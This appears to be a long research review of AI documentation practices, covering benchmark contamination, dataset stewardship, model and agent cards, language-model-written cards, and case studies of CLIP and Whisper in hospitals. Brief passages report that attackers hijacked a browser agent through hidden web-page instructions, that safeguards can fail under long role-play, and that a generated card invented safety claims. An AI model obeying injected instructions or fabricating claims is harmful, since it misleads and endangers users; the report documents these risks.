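OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the clearest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems affected, so readers can't use its findings to correct old scores.

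Canary strings would have done little to prevent this, because a string in the benchmark's files doesn't mark the original pages the repairs came from. The repairs were in public code before anyone made a benchmark from them, and developers deliberately train models on that code.

OpenAI's checks found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, so the company recommended it as a replacement. OpenAI later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct repairs and others passed incomplete ones, so a score could be too low or too high.

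OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from finding faults like those in SWE-bench Pro. NeurIPS instead requires researchers with accepted papers to make their datasets public, which makes errors easier to find but also helps web crawlers collect the questions.

### What happened to withdrawn datasets

Earlier research had shown that makers have little control over a dataset once others hold copies. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three collections of images of people: Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had withdrawn them after criticism. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), which summarises the findings, withdrawn datasets remained available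 on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets, and published papers used them hundreds of times in the months after withdrawal.

*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) notes that many dataset creators allow only non-commercial research but can't enforce this restriction once third parties have the data. It recommends that creators of sensitive datasets review each access request and refuse those that don't fit the dataset's purpose.

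Warnings are even harder to pass on when a dataset is derived from another. In CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan reports that at least 20 datasets incorporate and extend Labeled Faces in the Wild. In their datasheet for the original, Gebru and colleagues wrote that nobody should use it for law enforcement. Someone who downloads one of the 20 will see this warning only if its makers repeated it or the user looks up the original.

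The new Croissant field for source datasets lets software trace a dataset back to its origins. But the field holds a link to the original dataset, not its list of excluded uses, and the link may no longer work if the makers have withdrawn the data. Copying the excluded uses into the derived dataset's own file would be safer.

### Can documentation measure quality?

A datasheet can be complete even when the dataset is bad. Winata and colleagues argue that datasheets rely on open-ended questions with no criteria for a good answer, so reviewers can't use them to compare datasets. Conference checklists have a similar problem, because neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate when people labelled some of the data and a language model labelled the rest. Authors often give vague answers, and reviewers often lack the time or guidance to interpret them.

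Winata and colleagues propose DataRubrics, a scheme that rates a dataset on ten dimensions, including where the data came from, who labelled it, what instructions they followed and how the results were checked. The person or language model applying the scheme must give a reason for each rating and cite the relevant part of the dataset's paper. None of the dimensions covers which uses of the dataset are ruled out.

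Winata and colleagues tried the scheme on papers from 2022 to 2024. CVPR, a computer vision conference without a dataset checklist, had the lowest share of papers that described labelling instructions and quality checks. Checklists may improve documentation, but the gap could also reflect different habits between fields. At NeurIPS, accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to describe labelling instructions. Winata and colleagues take this to mean that the conference's policy influences everyone who submits, but it could equally mean that reviewers gave little weight to the instructions.

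Experts rated 100 NeurIPS papers and other experts checked their work, but when Winata and colleagues re-examined 100 of the ratings with help from GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong. The language model made similar mistakes when it rated papers automatically. Many errors were about whether people or software had written the labels, and one clear sentence in the paper could prevent them.

DataRubrics also shares a weakness with the datasheets it criticises. Raters judge only what the paper reports, so they can assess how well the makers documented their checks but not whether the checks worked. SWE-bench Verified would probably have rated well for quality assurance, because three experts had independently reviewed every problem before the benchmark was released. OpenAI found the benchmark's faults only when engineers examined the problems alongside models' answers.

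## How often do cards state limits, biases and excluded uses?

Estimates of the share of cards that discuss unsuitable uses range from under 10% to about 60%. Much of the difference comes from which cards researchers examined and what they counted as discussing unsuitable uses.

Three of the counts describe documentation in 2022. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each of 132 documents. Of these, 50 came from popular models on Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub projects with model cards, 28 from companies, and 30 from GitHub projects that didn't mention model cards. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) coded a random sample of 378 Hugging Face cards by hand. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani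 and colleagues (2024) used software to search 32,111 cards for particular sections.

The newer counts cover far fewer cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) checked 100 Hugging Face cards for 11 topics and graded each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched 18 cards of popular models for keywords. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) sorted the contents of 48 long cards under standard headings, showing which headings had no content.

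| Study | Cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents | Any explanation of when not to use the model | 32% |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards | A heading for intended use | 52.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Only cards with a filled-in section on uses | A discussion of misapplication in that section | 8.1% |
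| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Any mention of out-of-scope use | About 60% |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards | Content on intended use, limits, risks or misuse | 67% (12 cards) |
| Toma and colleagues | 48 long, popular cards | An entry on out-of-scope use | 60% (29 cards) |

The shares aren't directly comparable, because a card that describes a model's intended use would count in the figures from Lang Oreamuno and Wu even if it listed no excluded uses.

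### Why the counts differ

Liang and colleagues found 32,111 cards in 74,970 repositories, each of which holds the files for one model. They report that 44.2% of the repositories had a card, but 32,111 out of 74,970 is 42.8%. If 17.4% of the cards had a limitations section, only about 7.5% of all the repositories did. The repositories without cards matter less to users, because those with cards received 90.5% of downloads.

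Popular models also have fuller cards. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 39% of the top 100 cards, compared with about 20% of the next 900. The newer studies mostly covered popular models. Toma and colleagues started from the 1,000 most popular models and kept only cards with at least 1,000 words of description. Wu and colleagues dropped every model with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those still in their pool, and then sampled from the most popular tenth of the rest. Their 18 cards had a median length of about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular models generally. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval around 67% runs from about 44% to 84%.

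Searching for keywords adds another source of error, because makers don't use the same headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for information about usage. A search for "limitations" would miss a section called "Known issues", and could wrongly count a card that mentions the limitations of an earlier model. Suppose that 30% of cards really state limits, and that a search finds half of these and wrongly counts 3% of the others. It would report:

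$$0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.03 \approx 17\%$$

These error rates are invented, but they show that a low count can come partly from the search.

Reading by hand avoids this problem, but readers disagree. Bhat and colleagues first tried to rate how well each document covered a topic, but the ratings were too inconsistent to use. They then asked only whether the information was there, and even that took several rounds of rewriting before raters agreed reasonably well on the hardest questions. The raters also ignored most linked papers, and 45 of the 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising it, so some limits counted as missing may be in a paper. Counting them as missing still seems fair, since a developer who reads only the card won't see them either.

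The rise in the table from 32% in 2022 to 60% more recently could come entirely from the choice of cards, because none of these studies repeats an earlier method on newer cards. Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling in 2022 as Hugging Face grew.

### What a mention is worth

Some of the sections that researchers counted were empty. In the sample that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues coded, 52.4% of cards had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all the cards had nothing under that heading, so only about 21% had any text there. Dataset cards also had empty sections. Hugging Face's template supplied the headings, but only 9% of the entries under "Considerations for Using the Data" had any content.

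Other sections contain text that wouldn't help anyone decide whether to use the model. Salesforce wrote on one card that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. A model can still treat groups differently without that data, for instance by relying on postcodes, but the entry counts as a discussion of ethics. Bhat and colleagues contrast such entries with Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images. Nvidia warns that the model may fail in dim light and on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. A shop owner whose only camera is high above a dark car park would know from this warning to look for another model.

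Cards for popular models seem to have more disclaimers but no more information about flaws. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 11.6% of all limitations sections, but in 89.2% of those among the top 100 cards. Discussions of flaws in the data or model were about equally common in both groups.

Makers mention bias more often than they measure it. In the sample from Bhat and colleagues, 35% of documents discussed bias or ethics, but fewer than 10% backed this up with a measurement. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards mentioned either subject. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found a section on ethical considerations in only one card in 378 (0.3%), though they may not have counted bias warnings under other headings.

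Some makers warn of inherited bias. Liang and colleagues quote a card whose makers warn that their model may share the biases of BERT, the older Google language model it was built on. The warning is honest, but a developer still has to find out what those biases are and whether further training changed them. Disaggregated evaluation would help but remains rare. Of the 48 long cards that Toma and colleagues examined, 44 had no results for combinations of groups, the kind that exposed the smile detector's problem with older men.

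### Deployed agents and large developers

For finished agents, most of the gaps concern safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 45 topics for each of their 30 agents, and found none for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Eight of the topics concerned safety, including guardrails, isolation from other systems and outside testing. These topics accounted for 135 of the gaps, or 56% of the 240 safety entries.

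Developers had published the results of their own safety tests for only five of the 30 agents, while capability test scores had been published for nine. Safety entries were missing most often for business workflow agents (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics.

An agent's entry can contain as little detail as a model's. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested its Breeze agents for security weaknesses, but gives neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation from Perplexity for its browser agent, Comet, which works without asking for approval once a user has started it. Security researchers had already shown in 2025 that attackers could take control of Comet through instructions hidden on a web page.

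Developers may have tested their agents without publishing the documents. Staufer and colleagues used only public information up to the end of 2025, and only four companies sent substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. But customers choosing an agent have to rely on the same public information.

The largest developers also score poorly on a broader measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies usually reported tests of capability and risk, but did less to explain their methods, involve outsiders and make results reproducible. They also seldom reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers couldn't check for contamination.

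The fall may partly reflect changes to the index rather than companies becoming more secretive. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several of the 100 criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time. The newcomers alone are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the other nine companies would have averaged about 58 only if all four newcomers had scored zero. The stricter criteria may explain some of the rest, but separating their effect from a real decline would require scoring the 2025 disclosures by the 2024 rules.

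Any overall score also depends on its weights. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score public documents for 50 models, and gave Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI about 80%. Their scale puts 45% of its weight on safety tests and critical risks and only 3% on out-of-scope use, so a developer could leave out every excluded use and still score 97%. Despite the scale's emphasis on safety, the 50 models together still lost about three quarters of the points for reporting whether a model deceives people.

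### What users of open models still lack

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its makers can't monitor how people use downloaded copies or correct them, so the accompanying documents matter more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that these documents leave out what downstream developers most need.

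A study of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 found that all but two had a card, and 75.2% of the cards contained safety-related keywords. Within this group, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much makers wrote about safety and governance. The maker mattered far more, with Meta and Google using many more safety keywords than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

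Chae and colleagues first complain that safety warnings are too vague to act on. A model's maker might write that it "may generate harmful content" without reporting which tests were run, what went wrong, or what made the safeguards fail. A developer building a tutoring app, for example, would want to know whether the safeguards still work after a student has spent 20 messages drawing the model into a role-play.

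Their second complaint is that makers rarely disclose a model's heritage. Many open models learned partly from text that another model wrote, or from another model's ratings of their answers. Suppose an open model learned from the answers of a commercial chatbot that avoids questions about medicines. The open model may avoid those questions too, and a pharmacy that builds on it won't know whether this was a deliberate safeguard or a side effect of training. The pharmacy also can't tell whether benchmark questions reached the model through the chatbot's text.

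Only 21.2% of the models had an acceptable use policy, which lists uses that the maker forbids or restricts. Alibaba has such a policy for Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the 500, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it.

The proposed remedy is a separate safety card, along with a standard use policy and a licence that includes that policy. Developers would name the models that influenced theirs, the sources of any machine-written training data, and the failures they saw under realistic misuse. Benchmark scores would be optional.

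One objection to safety cards is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that those notices address ordinary consumers, while safety cards address developers with technical skills. They concede a second objection, that makers will disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting sites.

The case for disclosing a model's heritage is stronger than the case for reporting its failures under misuse. Makers already know which models they learned from, so they can report it without running any tests, and outsiders have no reliable way to work it out. Some makers may still prefer not to disclose it, particularly if they trained on a competitor's output without permission. Reporting failures under misuse takes much more work, because someone has to look for the failures first.

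### Having language models write the cards

Liang and colleagues wrote cards by hand for 42 models in an experiment on downloads, and each card took about 40 minutes. At that rate, writing cards for the 42,859 repositories in their data that lacked them would have taken more than 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. By February 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 2.6 million models.

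Several groups have therefore tried to automate the work. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers built a test of how well language models write cards for models and datasets. They collected 2,541 sets of sources, each with a research paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page about the same release. Language models also wrote the reference cards, in three steps:

1. One model picked out the passages relevant to each field of the card.
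2. Three small models each drafted a card from those passages.
3. Two larger models each checked the drafts against the sources and merged them.

People rated a sample of 100 merged cards and preferred them to a single unedited draft. The researchers then asked ten models to each write the card from the research paper alone. They measured completeness as the share of the reference card's filled-in fields that the new card also filled in. Three other language models rated the quality of a sample on a scale from 1 to 5.

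Quality scores and the share of fields filled in often diverged. For model cards, GPT-5-Mini scored well for quality, at 4.28, but filled in only 22% of the fields. The best performer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 and filled in 79%. It may have had an advantage because it had also picked the passages for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the judges.

Completeness averaged above 70% for explicit fields such as model details, but below 50% for ethical considerations. The drafts for the reference cards agreed closely on ethics, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of evidence in the sources. They recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

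The measure also doesn't penalize a new card for omitting a limit that the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page all leave out, because the reference card will omit it too.

Toma and colleagues compared generated cards with human-written ones. They removed the existing cards from 48 popular models and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any associated papers. Gemini had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where the sources lacked the information. A jury of language models then checked each section against the files and found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had one to three faulty sections each.

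"No errors" here means that the sources support the text, which can still be false. For example, the generated card for Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, gave the number of audio channels as 80, as in the research paper, but the model's settings file gives 128. The paper presumably describes an earlier version. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also on the jury that judged its own work, and nobody checked the verdicts by hand.

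| Field | Human cards with an entry (of 48) | Generated cards with an entry (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope uses | 29 | 32 |
| Ethical considerations | 35 | 33 |
| Caveats | 45 | 36 |
| Recommendations | 45 | 37 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 4 | 7 |

Generated cards had slightly more entries on out-of-scope use but fewer caveats and recommendations. This is probably because makers learn about a model's faults by using it and record some of what they learn only on the card. A model writing a card from just the paper and the files doesn't have access to that information.

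The same researchers also tried the safer task of having software rearrange existing cards, with clear instructions to add nothing. The software, which used an older Gemini model, still invented or misread something in 10.2% of the subsections. Ethical considerations were among the worst affected, with problems in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, the software copied the template's instructions as if they described the model. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't on the original card, so a reader could think DeepSeek had taken precautions it never documented.

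### Limits that nobody tested

A language model writing a card can correctly add some limits that the makers left out. If a settings file caps the input at 1,024 tokens, the model can add a warning against using longer documents. If the paper describes only English and Chinese training data, the model can list other languages as untested.

A language model can also point out missing tests. Given the smile detector's paper and data, it could usefully add to the card that the makers reported no results by skin type. But it couldn't state whether the detector misses more smiles on darker-skinned faces, or how many more, because no source contains the answer. It could only guess from results for other face-analysis systems, and the card would have to present this as a guess.

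A card can include a figure only after somebody has run the test. An AI agent could do much of that work if it had photographs with reliable skin type labels. The most successful automatic entries so far also came from software with access to the facts. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 appear to have come from model-building tools, which can record emissions during training.

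Bhat and colleagues instead left the writing to people. Their tool, DocML, shows the sections of a model card beside the code while a data scientist is building the model. In a trial with 16 people, those who had the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns. Writing the card during development is a better way to deal with untested limits than writing it afterwards, because a developer who notices a gap can still run the test.

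When no test exists, the best entry software can write is "Insufficient information", because it shows developers what to check themselves. A generated sentence such as "this model may produce biased results" hides the lack of a test. Yet in most of the counts above, that vague sentence would raise a card's score, while "Insufficient information" might not.

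## Do developers read cards and keep to them?

A card can change what developers build only if they read it and act on it. Counting cards shows only how often one was available. In Liang and colleagues' data, most downloads were of models with cards, but the data can't show how many downloaders had opened one.

Developers can keep to a card without reading it. A student who uses a research-only model for a thesis is following its intended use, perhaps without knowing that its makers specified one. A company might also read a warning, decide that its own safeguards are good enough, and carry on. Researchers have checked tens of thousands of models for cards, but recent interview studies of how people choose and document models included 8 to 18 people each. Most evidence about what developers do after reading a card comes from individual products.

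### How developers get a model without seeing its card

Developers often fetch a model by typing its name in a line of code, and a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers downloads and loads it. The card is in the same repository as the model's files, but the library doesn't display it. The developer needs only the model's name, which a tutorial, a colleague or a coding agent can supply.

Developers who visit a model's page may still miss the limits in its card. On the page for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, the code for loading the model comes before the card. The limits are even easier to miss with an installer, because it can fetch several models at once and the person running it may never learn their names.

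Pages for hosted copies and derived models may soften the original warnings or put them a click further away. OpenAI's card for Whisper, its speech recogniser, includes the sentence "We recommend against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", which also appears word for word on the page for another user's version on Hugging Face. But Microsoft's catalogue page for *openai-whisper-large*, last updated in April 2025, has the weaker advice that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains". A hospital following Microsoft's advice could therefore buy Whisper and use it carefully, even though OpenAI recommends against such use.

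For the newer Whisper large-v3, Microsoft shows a summary written by ChatGPT and tells readers to review the original card for intended uses, limitations and bias. Nvidia describes its own version as "ready for commercial use" and links to OpenAI's card. That phrase doesn't contradict OpenAI's warning, since a company could use Whisper commercially to subtitle cookery videos, but a developer in a hurry could take it to mean that the model suits any business.

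Copying the original text faithfully can also cause problems. The hosting service DeepInfra's page *openai/whisper-medium.en* retains OpenAI's statement that the primary intended users are AI researchers, although many of DeepInfra's customers are presumably building products. And when someone modifies a model, the original test results may no longer apply. Microsoft offers a compressed version of the smallest Whisper, calls it "only an optimization" of the original, and disclaims responsibility for its risks. But compression rounds the model's parameters, which can change its error rate.

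Further training can change a model much more. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic content. A card copied from the original would badly understate that risk. Whoever modifies a model should keep the original exclusions, mark the existing test results as predating the change, and rerun the tests that matter most.

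### What developers rely on instead

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who had published generative models, mostly adapted from existing ones. One active Hugging Face contributor found model cards too long and preferred to read a short description and then experiment. Another, who makes models for writing stories, said that users often skip the card and ask on Discord what the model does and whether they need to know anything else.

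Two developers whose teams had written detailed sections on bias and limitations received almost no response to them. One said that people call such a section good but "don't find it necessary". The lack of response is weak evidence that nobody read the sections, because a reader who decides against a model has little reason to tell its developers. But it discourages the writers, several of whom had come to doubt that the work was worthwhile.

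Some of these developers also left the testing to someone else. One didn't report bias because the training data was public and other people might already be checking it. Another, who tests models thoroughly for paying customers, runs only standard benchmarks on open models and leaves further testing to whoever builds on them. This can work only if the next developer knows about it, and someone who downloads the model without reading the card may assume its makers have already done the tests.

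Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, asked eight computer science researchers how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one of them put that reliance at 90%. Seven also relied heavily on trying models themselves. One picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Once the researchers found a model that worked, they tended to keep using it in later projects, so they had few occasions to consult documentation again.

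The eight participants trusted their peers most, independent evaluators less, and the companies that make the models least. That is a problem for model cards, which usually come from those companies. The interviews were about leaderboards (public rankings of models), so they don't show how many participants read cards, though at least one had consulted a company's technical documentation when choosing a model to analyse video. Participants also asked for information that a good card could supply, including failure rates, separate results for each task, and where a model came from.

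Public bodies involve a wider range of readers. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Most struggled to connect a benchmark score with their own use. Some said raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, even if another performed just as well in practice and suited the city's values better. A card with a large table of scores could therefore lead readers to a worse choice than a card with a few sentences about what the model gets wrong.

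Developers have good reason to prefer their own trials, which use their own data. Chae and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a gap between the performance makers claim and what other people get. But a short trial is likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, a developer who tries 50 inputs has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it, and would need to try about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A card can therefore add most by reporting rare faults, provided that the makers ran enough tests to find them.

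### What happened when 42 models got new cards

Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards affect how much people use a model. They selected models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face and had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards for 42 of them, averaging about 600 words. The team published 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, it randomly chose 92 similar models and left their pages unchanged.

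Downloads rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to cards, so comparing the same models before and after could mislead. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here T is the average weekly downloads of the models with new cards, and C is the same figure for the comparison models. "Before" and "after" each cover three weeks. The researchers first divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so a few very popular models wouldn't dominate the result. If downloads rose by 15% for models with new cards and by 5% for the others, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. The method assumes downloads would have changed equally in both groups without the new cards.

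| | Change for models with new cards (95% confidence interval) | Change for comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| First batch (26 models) | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second batch (16 models) | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The cards in the first batch had no measurable effect. In the second batch, downloads rose more than in the comparison group (p = 0.01), but the interval includes both a modest rise and a very large one.

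Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both batches. The holiday should also have reduced downloads of the comparison models, yet those rose slightly. Chance is at least as likely to explain the difference between batches. The second batch had only 16 models, so an unrelated surge in downloads of two or three of them could account for much of the rise.

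The combined average rise for the 42 models is about 12% if each model counts equally, but only about 3% if each batch is weighted by its statistical precision, because results in the second batch varied much more. The researchers called the increase moderate in the abstract of their preprint. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), doesn't mention the experiment.

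Even a large and certain rise in downloads would not show that people kept to the cards. Suppose 1,000 developers download a model each week, and 300 of them need it for something it does badly. If the model had a good card, those 300 might read it and choose another model, while 300 others whom the model suits might start downloading it. The count would stay at 1,000 even though the card had worked as intended. A card could also raise downloads by including code that is easy to copy, even if nobody read the limits listed below it.

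Later research is consistent with that possibility but can't confirm it. Among 66,909 Hugging Face models, Wu and colleagues found that popular ones had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub projects. This is only a correlation, and makers may put more work into the cards of models that already have many users. Downloads and likes were also only moderately correlated (0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so which models count as popular depends on the measure.

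A more direct experiment would add an exclusion to some cards and then check what people built. For example, researchers could count how many public applications of each model fall under the exclusion. They could also ask developers a question that only the card answers, which would measure reading separately from compliance, as download counts can't.

### CLIP and the ban on every deployed use

OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021. The model scores how well each of several captions fits a picture, so a developer can build an image classifier just by writing a list of labels. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists any deployed use, "whether commercial or not", as out of scope for now. It advises against even picture search in a restricted setting without thorough testing on a fixed list of labels.

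OpenAI's reason is that CLIP's performance varies greatly with the labels. It had tested the model on photographs of people, with labels that included crimes and animals, and found large differences by race and gender. These differences changed when OpenAI changed the list of labels. A developer who adds one label could therefore alter the results for all the others, and a test of the old list wouldn't reveal the change.

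One version of CLIP nevertheless had 6,420,782 downloads in a month, according to its page in August 2026. OpenAI's model card for a smaller version has the same exclusions, and that version's page showed 23,734,261 monthly downloads in July.

One well-known deployed use of CLIP is in Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022. Its first versions use the text half of CLIP to turn a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Stability AI sold access to the generator through its DreamStudio website, so part of CLIP was in a commercial product less than two years after OpenAI wrote the card. The original Stable Diffusion code also downloads CLIP by name, so a person could install and run the generator without seeing CLIP's page.

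Stable Diffusion's use of CLIP is out of scope under OpenAI's wording, but the main reason for the exclusion barely applies. Stable Diffusion doesn't use CLIP to sort pictures under a list of labels, so there is no list to get wrong. OpenAI also warns in the model card that the training data over-represents richer countries and younger, male internet users, which could affect the pictures a generator produces. A developer who dismissed the whole card because of its sweeping exclusion would miss that warning.

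Other developers have used much the same exclusion. Liang and colleagues list "Any production use of this model - whether commercial or not - is currently not intended" among typical sentences from the cards they studied. The wording is so close to CLIP's that one probably came from the other. Copying the sentence is easy, but the reason behind it may not apply to the new model. Readers who see the same exclusion on many cards may also start to treat it as boilerplate.

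CLIP's download count doesn't show how many people ignored the card. Wu and colleagues note that downloads include automated retrievals by other software. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) adds that some researchers may use Hugging Face to manage versions of their work, which makes download counts less meaningful. A research team that runs automated tests 200 times a day, each on a fresh machine, could generate 6,000 downloads in a month, so about 1,070 such teams could account for all 6.4 million.

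The count can also understate use. A company might download CLIP once, store its own copy, and use it to process pictures for a million customers. Some packaged versions of Stable Diffusion include the CLIP text encoder, so installing them adds nothing to CLIP's total. Very likely, some of the 6.4 million downloads were not for research, but we can't estimate what share from the count.

The card is also unclear about what a careful developer should do. Near the top, OpenAI writes that anyone deploying a model like CLIP must first study how it performs in the context where it will be used, which suggests that deployment is acceptable after enough testing. But the out-of-scope section says that all deployment is "currently" out of scope, and that wording was still there in 2026. A furniture shop that has tested CLIP on its own catalogue with a fixed list of labels can't tell from the card whether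 its product search is in scope.

OpenAI is much clearer about surveillance and face recognition, which are always out of scope however well the model performs. Keeping that permanent exclusion and replacing the general one with a required test would give the furniture shop a reason to read on and make the remaining exclusions easier to take seriously.

### Whisper in hospitals

On Whisper's Hugging Face page, OpenAI names AI researchers as the primary intended users and strongly recommends that anyone deploying the model first test it in their own setting. Yet people soon used Whisper far beyond research. In the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) found it in call centres, voice assistants and some versions of OpenAI's own ChatGPT.

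Whisper was also used in hospitals. The company Nabla had adapted it to medical language for a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had covered about 7 million visits.

Whisper sometimes adds words that nobody spoke. In one recording, a speaker described two girls and a lady, and Whisper added that they were Black. In another, it invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Nabla's managers knew about the fault and said they were working on it, so failing to read the card doesn't explain their decision.

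It is debatable whether Nabla's use was out of scope. OpenAI advised against "decision-making contexts" but didn't name medical records, and a consultation note isn't itself a decision. Nabla also required clinicians to edit and approve each note. But doctors later rely on those notes to choose treatments, so a false entry could still lead to the kind of harm OpenAI described.

A serious weakness in the safeguards was that Nabla's tool erased the original audio. The company cited data safety, but a clinician who doubted a sentence could check it only against memory. According to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Nabla detects invented text through clinicians' edits and feedback. This method can find only the errors that clinicians notice.

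*Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports that invented text appeared in Whisper's output but wasn't widespread. The main concern was errors that changed the meaning without looking wrong, such as "upper left canine" for "upper right canine". Correct grammar and tidy formatting make such errors easier to miss, and a dentist who misses one could remove the wrong tooth.

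*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises the best-known measurement of invented text, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence.

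A rate of 1% per short clip can mean a high rate per conversation. If a consultation is as long as 60 clips and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one containing invented text is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Length may partly explain why a University of Michigan researcher told the Associated Press that eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings contained invented text. None of these figures applies directly to Nabla's adapted version, and outsiders can't check its transcripts because the recordings no longer exist.

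Whisper makes up text far more often when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% on a different set of recordings without speech.

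| Test | Audio | Transcriptions with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Short clips of speech | About 1% |
| Barański and colleagues | No speech | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | No speech | 86.88% |
| Aparin and colleagues, after their fix | No speech | 27.33% |

The tests on audio without speech matter for a hospital because consultations contain pauses, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest. Koenecke and colleagues also found more invented text in transcripts of recordings with long pauses. A developer could reduce the risk by removing silence before passing the audio to Whisper, but would then need to test whether this also removes quiet speech.

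Aparin and colleagues' fix adjusts Whisper's internal activity as it processes audio, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. An earlier method, *Calm-Whisper* (2025), reduced invented text on recordings without speech by more than 80% with no such loss. Existing products don't get these fixes automatically. Each company has to learn that a fix exists, apply it and retest its product.

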